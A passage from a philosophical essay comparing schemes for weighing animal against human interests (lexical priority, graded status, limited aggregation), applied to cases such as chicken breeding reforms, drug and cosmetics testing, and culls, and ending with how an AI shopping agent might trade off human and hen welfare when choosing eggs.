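He therefore allows people to ignore possibilities that are much less likely than the main alternative, for example at odds of 1 to 99. The chance that sparing the hens kills the worker is far lower than that. Once the authorities ignore that risk, the two options are equally good for humans, and the choice depends on the hens' welfare.

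On his account, the right cut-off is the one that would have the best expected results if people followed it as a rule. Officials have limited time, and if they investigated every remote danger they would neglect more serious ones. But under a lexical rule, "best" means best for the upper tier, so the hens affect the choice of cut-off only when two cut-offs are equally good for human safety. If only the cull remains to be dealt with, ignoring the worker's risk no longer makes anyone safer, and the officials have to kill the hens. Lee-Stronach also concedes that the original problem could return for decision-makers who are better than humans at handling tiny probabilities.

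He thinks the answer for the 10,000 policies depends on whether a moral theory is about risks to particular people or about the chance that someone will die. A theory that specifies this no longer gives contradictory verdicts. But two people who both put human life first could specify it differently, and then disagree about whether to spare the hens.

Smith also lets people ignore sufficiently small (de minimis) risks, but he shows that whether a risk falls below a probability cut-off can depend on how outcomes are listed. Suppose a pile of 10 million painkillers contains 10 poisoned pills, and the cut-off is one in 5 million. You can cure a friend's headache by giving her a pill at random. Her chance of getting a poisoned pill is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if you list each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, so you can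 ignore them all. If you also list each harmless pill separately, you can ignore every outcome, which leaves nothing to base a decision on. Lee-Stronach instead compares each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome. This guarantees that something is left to consider, but the verdict can still change with the level of detail.

Smith's solution is to ask how much explanation an outcome would need if it happened. A fatal crash on a short drive to the pharmacy would need a special explanation, such as a brake failure, so the driver may ignore that risk. Picking a poisoned pill at random needs no special explanation, so nobody may ignore that risk, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned. Describing the pills in more detail doesn't change this.

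Under this rule, whether the authorities must kill the hens depends on where the one-in-a-billion risk comes from. If the disease could reach the worker only through a bizarre series of failures, the authorities may ignore the risk and spare the flock. If one of the flock's eggs contains an undetectable poison and the worker eats an egg at random, they must kill the hens. The two risks are equally likely and equally deadly, so it is hard to see why their source should decide whether a million hens are killed.

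Smith also acknowledges that an outcome can be abnormal but probable, so his rule could let people ignore a likely death. They could use a stricter cut-off when the stakes are high, but he still finds the possibility troubling. He claims only that people may ignore de minimis risks, so his rule permits the authorities to spare the hens but doesn't require it.

Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach try another approach. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, defend lexical priorities using ordinary expected utility theory. The lesser good has diminishing value, so that no amount of it can be worth as much as a life. For example, sparing n hens might have a value of

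10 × n ÷ (n + 1,000,000).

Sparing a million hens is then worth 5 units, and sparing any number is worth less than 10. The worker's life is worth 1,000, so it takes priority over any number of hens if her death is certain. But lowering her risk by one in a billion is worth only 0.000001 units, so the authorities should spare the flock. On these figures, enough hens can outweigh any risk to her life below 1%, and nobody has to ignore any possibility.

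However, sparing a second million hens adds only about 1.7 units, although each of them has as much to lose as each of the first million. The value also depends on how people group their choices. Sparing two flocks of 500,000 is worth 6.7 units in total (3.3 each) if the authorities consider them separately, but only 5 if they consider them together. Lee-Stronach discusses a donor who could similarly increase the moral value of curing headaches just by paying in instalments. He suggests assessing choices together when the same individuals' claims are still competing.

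### When enough animals prevail

Graded status gives sensible answers about tiny risks because it lets animals' interests add up, but critics object that it lets them add up without limit. With a status weight of 0.001, a thousand hens in pain count as much as one person in equally bad pain, so if you can relieve either the person or 1,001 hens, you should relieve the hens. It takes more hens to match a human death, because a hen has less to lose by dying. With the figures from the cull, each hen's death counts as 0.005 units, so the deaths of 200,000 hens are as bad as the worker's. A status weight of 0.000001 would raise that number to 200 million.

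Some people think that enough hens can outweigh a person. They can argue that a hen's pain should not count for less when a thousand other hens are also in pain, because it feels no better to her. They can also appeal to the way people treat small risks. Smith notes that most of us would drive to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, even if the drive had a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone. If 100 million people did this, they would cure 100 million headaches and kill one person on average. If the drivers were instead farmers fetching medicine for sick hens, someone who thinks that no number of hens could justify a human death would have to explain which of those drives was wrong. She might answer that the victim also benefited from living in a society where people are free to drive, whereas a person whom a rescuer abandons to save hens gets nothing in return.

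Others think this result refutes graded status. They argue that a thousand hens' pain isn't one enormous pain, because no hen feels more than her own. Lee-Stronach describes a related principle, the separateness of persons, which requires people to justify a choice to each individual it affects rather than add up everyone's interests. The person left in pain could complain that nobody in the other group was worse off than she was.

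But when the pains are equally bad, someone could make the same complaint on behalf of each hen. The person's claim is stronger only if her status makes it so, and graded status already accounts for that. The objection is more convincing when each animal loses very little, as in the earlier case of a million itching chickens and a dying person.

Large numbers can also outweigh doubts about whether animals suffer at all. Magnus Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, defends giving extreme suffering priority over mild suffering, whoever feels it. He imagines a choice between helping a billion small beings, each with a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, and a million larger beings, each with a 51% chance. The expected number capable of extreme suffering is 100 million among the small beings and 510,000 among the larger ones, so expected value favours the small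 beings by almost 200 to 1, even though they probably can't suffer extremely. Vinding cautions that such estimates may be unreliable and that people shouldn't rely on the calculation alone.

The same arithmetic can make a lexical rule favor animals over humans if the rule bases priority on mental capacities instead of species. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that hens have the capacities that would put them in the upper tier. Killing a million hens would then destroy 0.001 upper-tier lives in expectation, a million times the expected loss from the worker's one-in-a-billion risk. A defender of the rule who tolerates no risk to the worker would have to spare the hens because of a possibility she thinks is almost certainly false.

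### Claims too weak to add up

Limited aggregation is a middle course between adding up all interests and refusing to add any. Its defenders include the philosophers Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve. Lee-Stronach explains Voorhoeve's version, which compares individuals' claims to be helped one at a time. People should disregard any claim far weaker than one it competes with, then add up the rest and satisfy the group of claims with the greatest total. On this view, no number of mild headaches can outweigh a life, but enough serious injuries might.

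To apply this to animals, we must decide whether to compare claims before or after discounting them for status. Suppose a claim is irrelevant if it is less than a twentieth as strong as a competing one, and a hen has a status weight of 0.001. Before the discount, a hen that would suffer 500 units has a relevant claim against a person who would lose 1,000 units by dying. After the discount, the hen's claim is worth 0.5 and is irrelevant, so no number of such hens can outweigh the person's life.

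But a claim worth 0.5 is relevant against a person who would lose only 1 unit of pleasure, and three such claims together outweigh hers. Discounting first therefore gives human life priority over any number of hens without giving the same priority to minor human pleasures. Defenders of a narrow upper tier want much the same result, and this approach achieves it without a list of privileged interests.

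Limited aggregation has trouble with intermediate claims, however. Suppose a rescuer can help only one of these groups, and the figures already include the discount for status:

| Group | Strength of each claim | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dying person | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Injured dogs | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Injured hens | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A dog's claim is a tenth as strong as the person's, so it is relevant, and the dogs win by 2,000 to 1,000. A hen's claim is a tenth as strong as a dog's, so the hens beat the dogs. But a hen's claim is a hundredth as strong as the person's, which is too weak to be relevant, so the person beats the hens. This is a cycle, like those that tolerance bands produce.

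Voorhoeve avoids the cycle by eliminating irrelevant claims first. The hens' claims are irrelevant to the person's, so the rescuer disregards the hens and then chooses the dogs over the person. Lee-Stronach reports Johanna Privitera's objection that this is unfair to the group with the weakest claims. If the person hadn't been there, the rescuer would have chosen the hens over the dogs. She disregarded the hens only because of the person, whom she then left to die.

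### A series of small steps

Suppose 21 kinds of being are lined up from an ordinary adult human to a hen, each with a slightly simpler mind than the one before. It seems plausible that saving two beings of one kind is better than saving one of the kind just before it. If so, saving two of the second kind would be better than saving the human, saving four of the third would be better still, and so on. After 20 steps, saving 2^20 hens, or 1,048,576, would be better than saving the human.

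Lexical priority is incompatible with this conclusion, so its defenders must reject one of the steps or deny that the steps together lead to it. If a human loses 1,000 units by dying and a hen loses 5, as in the cull, anyone who accepts every step must give a hen a status weight of at least about 0.0002.

The beings could be real. Humans and hens share a distant ancestor, so in principle one could trace a line from a woman back through her mother and grandmother to that ancestor, then forward through other descendants to a hen. Neighbours in the line would have had almost identical minds. If all humans have lexical priority over all animals, there must have been a first human whose life mattered more than any number of lives like her mother's.

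A defender might reply that nearly all of these individuals are dead, so nobody needs to decide how to treat them. That makes the rule easier to use, but it also makes the reason for human priority depend on which species happened to go extinct. Kagan's levels of status also create sudden changes, but limited ones. A being just below a boundary might count for half as much as one just above it, so enough beings below the boundary could still outweigh one above it.

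The same argument works for harms. Suppose human pains of 100 units or more belong in the upper tier, and lesser pains are weighed against animal suffering at w = 0.001. A person with 100 units of pain then takes priority over any number of hens in agony. If her pain falls to 99.9 units, a change she might not even notice, it counts the same as the combined suffering of 1,998 hens at 50 units each. Lee-Stronach thinks it would be dogmatic to insist on such a sharp boundary in a series of headaches that vary smoothly in severity.

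One response is that the boundary exists but is vague, just as there is no exact height at which people become tall. Lee-Stronach considers this defence of Voorhoeve's view and points out that it leaves people without guidance when competing claims are similar. Another response is to accept each step but deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. This lets the dying person take priority over the hens, but it also allows cycles.

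Diminishing value offers a subtler response. Suppose each being is worth half as much as the one before, and no number of beings of the same kind can be worth more than 10 times as much as one of them:

| Position in the line | Value of one | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 10 |
| Second | 0.5 | 5 |
| Third | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Fifth | 0.0625 | 0.625 |

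Enough beings of any kind can now outweigh one being of the kind before, but no number of fifth beings can outweigh one human, because 0.625 is less than 1. The argument fails at the step from individuals to groups, because enough fifth beings can outweigh one fourth being but not a group of fourth beings large enough to outweigh the human.

No individual therefore has absolute priority over a being with an almost identical mind. But a large enough group still has absolute priority over any number of slightly simpler beings, and a defender of this view has to explain why. She must also accept that saving each additional hen does less good than saving the one before, even though each hen has just as much to lose.

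## Which human practices each scheme permits

Kagan believes that animals count for less than people, and he worries that readers will take this as a defence of how people treat animals now. But he thinks animals still count enough that there is "simply no justification whatsoever for anything close to current practices." He warns that his book doesn't contain the argument for this verdict. The argument would need a detailed theory of how status affects what people owe to animals, and he thinks such a theory is a long way off.

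He admits that defenders of equal consideration have an easier job. Nobody thinks people treat chickens the way morality requires them to treat one another, so anyone who applies the same principles to both can condemn farming at once. Someone who accepts graded status also has to show that the weight given to chickens' interests isn't small enough to excuse farming. A small enough weight would excuse almost anything, so much depends on how small it would have to be to excuse farming.

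### The break-even weight

The break-even weight is the status weight at which a practice's benefit to humans exactly equals its weighted harm to animals. To find it, take what people would lose by ending or reforming the practice and divide it by the harm that animals would avoid, with both in the same unit:

break-even weight = human benefit lost ÷ animal harm avoided

In the earlier dinner example, the break-even weight is 2 ÷ 50, or 0.04. The lower this weight, the harder a practice is to defend, because even people who think animals count for very little have to object to it. If the weight is above 1, the practice is permitted even when animals count as much as people, at least for someone who only adds up welfare.

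### A reform for chickens raised for meat

People kill about 74 billion chickens a year, almost ten for every person on Earth, according to Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly*. Modern breeds gain muscle faster than their bones can develop to support it, and lameness is very common. In 2016, 30 non-profit organisations set up the European Chicken Commitment, also known as the Better Chicken Commitment. According to Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment*, companies that join must use slower-growing breeds and give the birds more space, natural light and a more interesting environment.

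Slower-growing birds live longer, so they could suffer more before slaughter. Welfare Footprint's *The Better Chicken Commitment* addresses this by comparing a conventional bird that reaches 2.5 kg in 42 days with a slower-growing one that takes 56. The researchers count hunger, fear and frustration as pain, and they sort pain into four levels defined in Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories*. An animal can ignore Annoying pain most of the time. Hurtful pain makes ordinary activities harder. Disabling pain is continuously distressing and prevents most enjoyment. Excruciating pain is unbearable even for a few seconds.

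For each problem, such as lameness or heat stress, the researchers estimate how long each level of pain lasts and what share of birds it affects. If a condition causes 10 hours of Disabling pain in 70% of birds, Welfare Footprint counts 7 hours for the average bird. By this method, the reform spares each bird at least 33 hours of Disabling pain (range 13 to 53). This is a reduction of about 66%, from roughly 50 hours for a conventional bird to roughly 17 for a slower-growing one.

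Shoppers buy chicken by weight, and slower-growing birds yield less meat. Gittins, Douglas and Townsend (2024), in *Costs and implications of the European Chicken Commitment in the EU*, estimate that meat makes up 56.29% of a conventional bird's live weight and 49.94% of a slower-growing bird's. A 2.5 kg conventional bird therefore yields about 1.41 kg of meat, and a slower-growing bird of the same weight yields about 1.25 kg. Producing a kilogram of meat takes 0.71 of a conventional bird and involves about 35.5 hours of Disabling pain, compared with 0.80 of a slower-growing bird and about 13.6 hours. The reform avoids about 22 hours of Disabling pain per kilogram of meat.

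Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system on economics* gives average production costs for six European countries, with 2024 as the base year. A kilogram of meat costs €2.37 to produce in the conventional system and €2.84 under the commitment, a difference of 46 cents, or 19.4%. Since the commitment avoids 22 hours of Disabling pain per kilogram, each hour avoided costs about 2 cents. If producers passed on the whole increase, someone who ate 25 kg of chicken a year would pay less than €12 extra and prevent about 550 hours.

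The human cost is still in euros, while the harm to chickens is in hours of pain. Suppose sparing a person an hour of Disabling pain is worth €10. The 46 cents is then worth as much as sparing a person 0.046 hours of that pain, and the break-even weight is 0.046 ÷ 22, or about 0.0021. On that assumption, anyone who gives a chicken's pain more than about a five-hundredth of the weight of equally bad human pain should favour the reform.

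### Changing the assumptions

The €10 is an assumption that needs testing. At €1 an hour, relief from pain that stops nearly all enjoyment would be worth only €16 over a 16-hour waking day. That seems low, since Welfare Footprint defines this as pain people would trade important resources and their own safety to avoid. At €100 an hour, the same relief would be worth €1,600.

The cost is also in dispute. Gittins and colleagues, consultants who wrote their report for the European poultry trade association AVEC, put the increase at 75.6 cents per kilogram. They expect slower-growing birds to need 11 more days to reach final weight, while Wageningen University & Research assumes 7. Poultry World's *Transition to European Chicken Commitment has a major impact* reports a still higher estimate from ZDG, the German poultry trade association. ZDG includes the cost of hatcheries, feed mills and slaughterhouses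 running below capacity, for a total increase of 54.2%. On Gittins and colleagues' starting cost of €2.02, that is about €1.09.

These are the break-even weights if the reform avoids 22 hours per kilogram:

| Extra cost per kg of meat | Human pain at €1 an hour | At €10 an hour | At €100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.46 (Wageningen University & Research) | 0.021 | 0.0021 | 0.00021 |
| €0.76 (Gittins and colleagues) | 0.035 | 0.0035 | 0.00035 |
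| €1.09 (ZDG) | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.00050 |

The value placed on relieving human pain matters much more here than which cost estimate is used. Reasonable people could disagree about the value of an hour's relief by a factor of ten or more, while the highest cost estimate is less than two and a half times the lowest.

The pain estimates are uncertain too. If the reform spares each bird only 13 hours, the bottom of the range, and a conventional bird still suffers 50, the saving falls to about 6 hours per kilogram because the farm also needs more birds. With ZDG's cost and €10 an hour, the break-even weight would be about 0.019. For hurtful pain, the central estimate is 79 fewer hours per bird, but the range runs from 260 hours fewer to 99 hours more.

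Other omissions make the case for reform look weaker than it is. The estimates exclude infections, skin burns from dirty litter and several other problems that are more common in fast-growing birds. They also cover the parent birds separately. Farmers severely restrict the parents' feed because birds bred for fast growth become obese if they eat freely and live to breeding age. Each female breeder suffers at least 2,000 hours of Disabling pain from hunger, and Welfare Footprint estimates that slower-growing breeds would spare her about 1,800 of those hours.

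The break-even weight of 0.0021 assumes that an hour of Disabling pain is as bad for a chicken as it is for a person. Welfare Footprint takes no position on this and leaves any adjustment between species to a separate final step. If a chicken can feel only a tenth as much, the avoided harm shrinks to a tenth and the break-even weight rises to 0.021. Because that adjustment already accounts for the chicken's capacity for welfare, anyone who makes it has to avoid also lowering the status weight for the same reason.

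### What it would take to condemn chicken farming

Kagan says that animals count for far more than people's treatment of them suggests. He could accept a weight as low as 0.01 and still condemn fast-growing breeds on most of the assumptions in the table. Someone using €10 an hour and Wageningen University & Research's cost would need a weight below about 0.002 to defend those breeds.

Whether that adds up to a moral horror depends on the scale. If all 74 billion chickens suffered as much as the average conventional broiler, they would endure 3.7 trillion hours of Disabling pain a year, or about 460 hours for each person on Earth. At a weight of 0.1, that is as bad as every person suffering 46 hours of it a year. At 0.002, it is as bad as every person suffering a little under an hour. That is still an enormous total, though fewer people would use Kagan's phrase for it.

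Kagan also explores rights whose strength varies with status, and such rights would make his verdict easier to support. In the version Lloyd describes, people may harm a being only if the benefit is a large enough multiple of the harm. With the earlier figure of 1,000 for a person, the multiple for a chicken is 1,000 times its status weight. Conventional breeding gives people a benefit of about 0.0021 for each unit of harm, so it would violate a chicken's rights at any status weight above about 0.000002. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, but any large figure has a similar effect. If farmers need special justification for causing harm, the practice can be wrong even at a status weight far too small to make it wrong in a simple sum of benefits and harms.

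It is easier to condemn fast-growing breeds than chicken farming as such. Suppose that, after subtracting the price of each, diners value a kilogram of conventional chicken at €5 more than the best plant-based alternative. Ending production would then cost them €5 per kilogram and avoid 35.5 hours of Disabling pain, for a break-even weight of about 0.014 at €10 an hour. Once farmers have switched to slower-growing birds, ending production would cost diners about €4.54 and avoid only 13.6 hours, which raises the break-even weight to 0.033. Someone with a weight of 0.02 should therefore favour abolishing conventional farming if that is the only alternative, but prefer reform if both are possible.

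This sum leaves out death and any pleasure in the birds' lives. Faunalytics' *The Unintended Consequences Of Slow-Growing Chickens* describes a study in which the switch cut Disabling pain by 75% in a scenario for American cut meat but increased the number of birds by 48%. Even if the 75% is a per-bird figure, total Disabling pain falls by 63%, since 0.25 × 1.48 is 0.37. Someone who mainly objects to the pain should welcome that, but someone who mainly objects to the killing has to weigh it against 48% more deaths, and has a stronger reason to prefer that people eat less chicken.

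For eggs, we can reverse the calculation to find how much a reform may cost. Welfare Footprint estimates that moving a hen from a conventional cage to an aviary, a cage-free indoor system, spares her 275 hours of Disabling pain. At about 320 eggs per hen, that is roughly 10 hours per dozen. With a status weight of 0.002 and an hour of human pain valued at €10, the move is worthwhile if it costs less than about 21 cents a dozen. A weight of 0.02 raises that limit to about €2.

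Economists could also value the whole of a hen's life instead of only her hours of severe pain. Faunalytics' *The Price Of Welfare* describes the AQALY, a measure that combines the quality of an animal's life with its length. Hens in conventional cages score 0.2 a year and hens in larger, enriched cages score 0.6, a gain of 0.8 over two years. Suppose a year of good human life is worth €50,000, and a year of good life is worth as much to a hen as to a person. At a status weight of 0.002, the larger cage is then worth €80 per hen. The aviary, valued only by the Disabling pain it prevents, is worth €5.50. Two people who use the same status weight could reach opposite verdicts because they measured welfare differently.

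### The other schemes on the farm

If every human interest has lexical priority, the reform fails if it makes people worse off overall, no matter how much pain it prevents. But its effects on people aren't only financial. Wageningen University & Research expects the switch to cut antibiotic use by 80% to 85%, which would help slow the spread of resistant bacteria. It also expects greenhouse gas emissions to rise by 11% per kilogram of meat, and Faunalytics notes that ammonia emissions may double or triple. Anyone applying this rule would have to compare all these human effects, and could ignore the chickens unless the effects cancelled out exactly.

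A rule that gives priority only to vital interests, such as survival and freedom from severe pain, faces a related problem, because antibiotic resistance and air pollution can both kill people. If the rule covers every small change in those risks, the larger risk decides the matter and the birds never count. If people may disregard effects that are remote and roughly balanced, only a price rise remains. For most shoppers this affects no vital interest, so people weigh it against the birds' pain in the lower tier. A weight of 0.1 is nearly fifty times the break-even weight, so the rule forbids conventional breeds.

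An exact tie-breaker has the same result as priority for all human interests. If the tie-breaker instead has a band of €1 per decision, so that smaller cost differences count as ties, a shopper choosing a kilogram of chicken must buy the slower-growing bird, which costs 46 cents more. A regulator deciding for a whole country may still allow fast-growing breeds, because ruling them out would cost many millions.

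### The best case for present farming

Defenders of present practices can accept that chickens feel pain and still oppose the reform. They could say that a chicken has a tenth of a person's capacity for pain and a status weight of 0.005, so that an hour of its Disabling pain counts for 0.0005 of a person's. The reform would then be worth about 11 cents a kilogram, well below the 46 cents it costs. Two thousand chickens in pain would count as much as one person in similar pain, which many people would find generous to the chickens. The arithmetic doesn't refute this view, but the view needs both numbers to be very low. If a chicken had half a person's capacity for pain, or a status weight of 0.025, the reform would be worth about 55 cents a kilogram, more than it costs. Defenders therefore need a good reason for choosing figures that low.

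Defenders of fast-growing chicken breeds have a stronger argument from nutrition. Chicken is a source of protein, and a price rise matters more to families that struggle to buy food. If a family would go without adequate food, a vital interest is at stake, and the loss is greater than the price rise suggests. The argument is strongest where people have no affordable substitute. Where they can eat beans, or can afford slower-growing chicken with a subsidy, it is a better argument for helping poor families than for keeping fast-growing breeds for everyone.

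Farmers' livelihoods are also at risk. Gittins and colleagues estimate that the EU would need 9,692 new poultry houses, at a cost of €8.24 billion, to maintain its output of chicken meat under the commitment. Without new buildings, output from the affected farms would fall by 41%. Imports would probably fill part of the gap, and if they came from farms with worse conditions, the reform would help chickens less than calculated. In Poultry World's *Animal welfare group clashes with European poultry trade organisation*, Dr Jones of the animal welfare group calls the increase in production costs undeniable, but argues that producers can and must reduce the harmful effects by changing their practices.

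The cost per kilogram already includes housing and labour, so adding new sheds and wages would count them twice. Some of the extra cost goes to workers, because fewer birds per shed means more labour per kilogram. But a small average loss can include heavy losses for a few people. A farmer with a large loan on a shed that is no longer profitable could lose her home, while each shopper loses a few cents. Her loss is a good reason to introduce the reform slowly or compensate her, but it would justify keeping the old breeds only if neither were possible.

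Culture is harder to value in money. A family recipe or a festival meal connects people with their parents and neighbours, and what they would pay for the ingredients may be a poor measure of what they would lose. At a weight of 0.1 and €10 an hour, switching breeds avoids harm worth about €22 per kilogram, so the cultural loss would have to exceed that to justify not switching. Few traditions depend on how fast the chicken grew, so culture is a weak defence of fast-growing breeds. It is a stronger argument against ending chicken farming altogether, which would avoid harm worth about €35 per kilogram but would also end some traditions.

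### Testing medicines

Suppose researchers test a new painkiller on 1,000 rats, each of which suffers 20 hours of Disabling pain. Suppose also that the study has a 5% chance of sparing 10,000 patients 100 hours each, or a million hours in total. Its expected benefit is 50,000 hours, compared with 20,000 hours of harm. The break-even weight is 2.5, so graded status permits the study at every weight up to 1. Equal consideration also permits the study, unless that view includes rights that forbid harming the rats.

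If another study with the same number of rats mostly repeats earlier work and has only a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to the same benefit, the expected benefit falls to 100 hours and the break-even weight to 0.005. The study is then permissible if a rat's weight is 0.001, but not if it is 0.1. Under graded status, the case for a study depends on how likely that particular study is to help and whether researchers could have learned the same thing without it. Defenders of animal research often point instead to medicines that it helped to produce.

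Both lexical rules permit even the second study, because relief from severe pain is a vital interest and the study slightly increases the expected relief. But the rules give priority to patients rather than to research, so if a hospital could spare more patients by spending the money on existing treatments, both would require it to do that and leave the rats alone. The two rules differ when the drug treats baldness instead of pain. Priority for all human interests still permits the experiment, while under priority for vital interests, whether it is permitted depends on the weights.

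A tie-breaker scheme, like the European replacement rule, forbids either painkiller study if a method without animals would serve people about as well. Otherwise it permits both.

### Testing cosmetics

Suppose a company wants to test a new lipstick ingredient on 200 rabbits, each of which would suffer 30 hours of Disabling pain, for a total of 6,000 hours. If 100,000 customers would each value the new lipstick at one cent more than the old one, the benefit is €1,000. At €10 an hour, that equals 100 hours of human pain relief, so the test breaks even if an hour of rabbit pain counts about 0.017 times as much as an hour of human pain.

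If a million customers wanted the lipstick, the break-even weight would rise to 0.17, and someone who gives rabbits a weight of 0.1 would have to permit the test. Graded status lets tiny human pleasures add up just as animal pains do. Anyone who finds this verdict repugnant could compare claims one at a time, as limited aggregation does. No customer has more than a cent at stake, while each rabbit faces more than a day of serious pain.

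The company might reply that the test serves a vital interest because it protects customers' eyes and skin. If its only options are to sell the new lipstick tested or untested, a rule that gives vital interests priority permits the test. But the company could also keep selling the old lipstick, which is just as safe. Customers' vital interests are then protected equally well without the test, the new lipstick is worth only a cent to each customer, and a weight of 0.1 rules out the test in the case with 100,000 customers.

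Priority for all human interests permits the test for either number of customers. A tie-breaker with a €1 band on the total loss also permits it, since giving up the lipstick would cost people €1,000 in total. If the band applied to each customer's loss separately, the tie-breaker would forbid the test.

### Rats in the kitchen

Rats can spread disease and spoil food, so controlling them can serve a vital human interest, but there is still a choice of method. Suppose a restaurant could either use a slow poison that causes each of 20 rats 50 hours of Disabling pain, or spend €100 more to seal the building and use traps that kill instantly. Both methods protect diners equally well. The more expensive one avoids 1,000 hours of pain for the price of 10 hours of human pain relief, so the break-even weight is 0.01.

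A rule that gives vital interests priority permits the restaurant to get rid of the rats, but with a weight of 0.1 for lesser interests it forbids the poison if traps protect people equally well. If the traps were slower and a customer might fall ill in the meantime, the same rule would require the poison, however much the rats suffered. Priority for all human interests permits the poison because it is cheaper, and so does a tie-breaker with a band of €1. With a band of €150, the restaurant would have to use the traps.

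Sealing the building might be cheaper in the long run, since rats will keep coming back if they can still get in. If it costs the restaurant less over ten years, every scheme that counts animals at all favours it. A manager who looks only at this month's bill may therefore wrongly think she faces a conflict between people and rats.

### Fishing for pleasure

Someone who fishes because she has nothing else to eat resembles Tom, Kagan's castaway, and both lexical rules permit her to keep fishing. An angler who fishes for fun has less at stake. Suppose she values a day's fishing at €30 more than her next favourite pastime. At €10 per hour of pain relief, that €30 equals 3 hours. She catches five fish, and each suffers 2 hours of Disabling pain as it dies, for a total of 10 hours. The break-even weight is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3.

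Graded status therefore permits the trip at a weight of 0.1 but rules out conventional chicken at the same weight. This is because a kilogram of conventional chicken involves more than three times as much pain as the five fish suffer, and switching to a slower-growing bird is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a day's fishing. If there is only a 50% chance that fish feel pain, the expected harm is halved and the break-even weight rises to 0.6, which makes the trip easier to justify. Counting the years of life that the fish lose would lower the break-even weight again.

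Priority for all human interests permits the fishing trip, and so does a tie-breaker unless its band exceeds €30. Under priority for vital interests, the result depends on how lesser interests are treated. If people add these up with a weight of 0.1, the angler may fish. But VanDeVeer's interest-sensitive principle compares interests by kind and doesn't allow a peripheral human interest to override an animal's basic interest in avoiding severe pain. Under this principle, recreational fishing is wrong if fish suffer severely, however much the angler enjoys it.

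Graded rights would also rule out the fishing trip. With Lloyd's formula and a weight of 0.1, the benefit would have to be at least 100 times the harm, or 1,000 hours, but the angler gains the equivalent of 3 hours. So an objection to fishing may depend more on whether fish have rights than on how much weight their pain receives.

### Culling wild animals

Culls differ from the other cases because killing some animals may help others. Suppose a herd of deer has outgrown its food supply. Shooting 100 of them would cause 100 hours of Disabling pain in total but would save 150 others from 200 hours of starvation each. Leaving aside the lives lost, the cull avoids a net 29,900 hours of pain. If the cull makes no difference to people, graded status at any positive weight, both lexical rules and the tie-breaker recommend it.

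The schemes disagree about the cull once somebody has to pay for it. If it costs taxpayers €3,000, enough for 300 hours of human pain relief, it is worth the money only if deer have a weight above about 0.01. A lower weight leads people to leave the deer to starve rather than to kill more animals. Priority for all human interests and the tie-breaker with a €1 band would also let them starve, but a rule that puts only vital interests first recommends the cull if the money would not have saved lives and deer have a weight of 0.1.

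If deer cause fatal road accidents, both lexical rules favour whatever prevents the most human deaths, which might be fences rather than shooting. A conservationist might want to kill introduced predators to save a rare bird. None of the three formulas values a species apart from what it contributes to the welfare of people and individual animals, so she needs either to show that saving the bird improves that welfare or to add another value to the sum.

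Graded rights can forbid a cull that would increase total welfare. Deer have a claim not to be shot under such a scheme, and if it is strong enough, hunters may not shoot them even to prevent much more suffering in others. Someone who raises animals' status to protect them from farming may therefore have to let more of them die in the wild.

### Why the order of strictness changes

A lexical rule puts at least some human interests beyond challenge, but it does not always allow people to do more to animals than graded status does. For example, the break-even weight for fast-growing chicken breeds is 0.0021. Someone who accepts graded status and gives a chicken a weight of 0.001 should therefore permit these breeds, while someone who puts vital human interests first and uses a weight of 0.1 for everything else should forbid them.

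Graded status applies the same weight to decisions about dinner and about human deaths. With the earlier figures for the poultry cull, a weight of 0.1 would make the deaths of 2,000 hens as bad as the death of one farm worker. People who lower the weight to protect the worker also discount the chicken's pain when only the price of a meal is at stake. The second person might use a higher weight because a lexical rule protects the worker separately, so its defenders can count animals for much more in ordinary decisions.

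The order reverses for the unpromising painkiller study, which graded status forbids at a weight of 0.1 and priority for vital interests permits. If supporters of the two schemes use the same weight, they disagree only when vital human interests are at stake.

The verdicts below use €10 an hour for human pain, a weight of 0.1 under the rule for vital interests, and a tie-breaker band of €1 per decision. They leave out indirect effects on human health.

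| Practice | Graded status | Priority for all human interests | Priority for vital interests only | Tie-breaker | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing chickens | Permits below 0.0021 | Permits | Forbids | Forbids for a shopper buying 1 kg, permits for a regulator | The cost of each hour of pain avoided |
| Promising painkiller study | Permits at any weight | Permits | Permits | Permits | Whether another method would work as well |
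| Unpromising painkiller study | Permits below 0.005 | Permits | Permits | Permits | The chance that it helps patients |
| Cosmetics test, 100,000 customers | Permits below 0.017 | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Whether the company can keep the old product |
| Slow rat poison | Permits below 0.01 | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Whether the kinder method protects people equally |
| Fishing for pleasure | Permits below 0.3 | Permits | Permits | Permits | Whether fish suffer, and whether they have rights |
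| Culling starving deer | Recommends above 0.01 | Leaves them to starve | Recommends | Leaves them to starve | The cost, and whether killing is worse than letting die |

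## How each scheme would act inside an AI system

A cook can reconsider how much chickens count each time she shops. If an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, shops for her, somebody has to settle the question in advance or let the agent pick up an answer during training. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues that designers can't stay neutral. Moret draws on Seth Baum's list of three things that designers of a value-learning system have to decide themselves: whose views or interests count, how to measure them, and how to combine them.

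Suppose the cook's agent can buy three kinds of eggs. The human score covers price, taste and convenience, the hen score covers the hens' welfare, and both use the same scale:

| Eggs | Human welfare | Hen welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Cage | 100 | −60 |
| Barn | 99.5 | −30 |
| Free-range | 90 | −5 |

A designer could give the agent an exchange rate between the two scores, rank one score above the other, or write an order of priorities and train the agent to follow it.

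### An exchange rate

The simplest method is to have the agent choose the eggs with the highest value of H + wA. When w is 1, the agent chooses free-range eggs, which score 85, against 69.5 for barn and 40 for cage. When w is 0.3, it chooses barn eggs, which score 90.5, against 88.5 for free-range and 82 for cage. When w is 0.01, it chooses cage eggs, which score 99.4, just ahead of barn eggs at 99.2.

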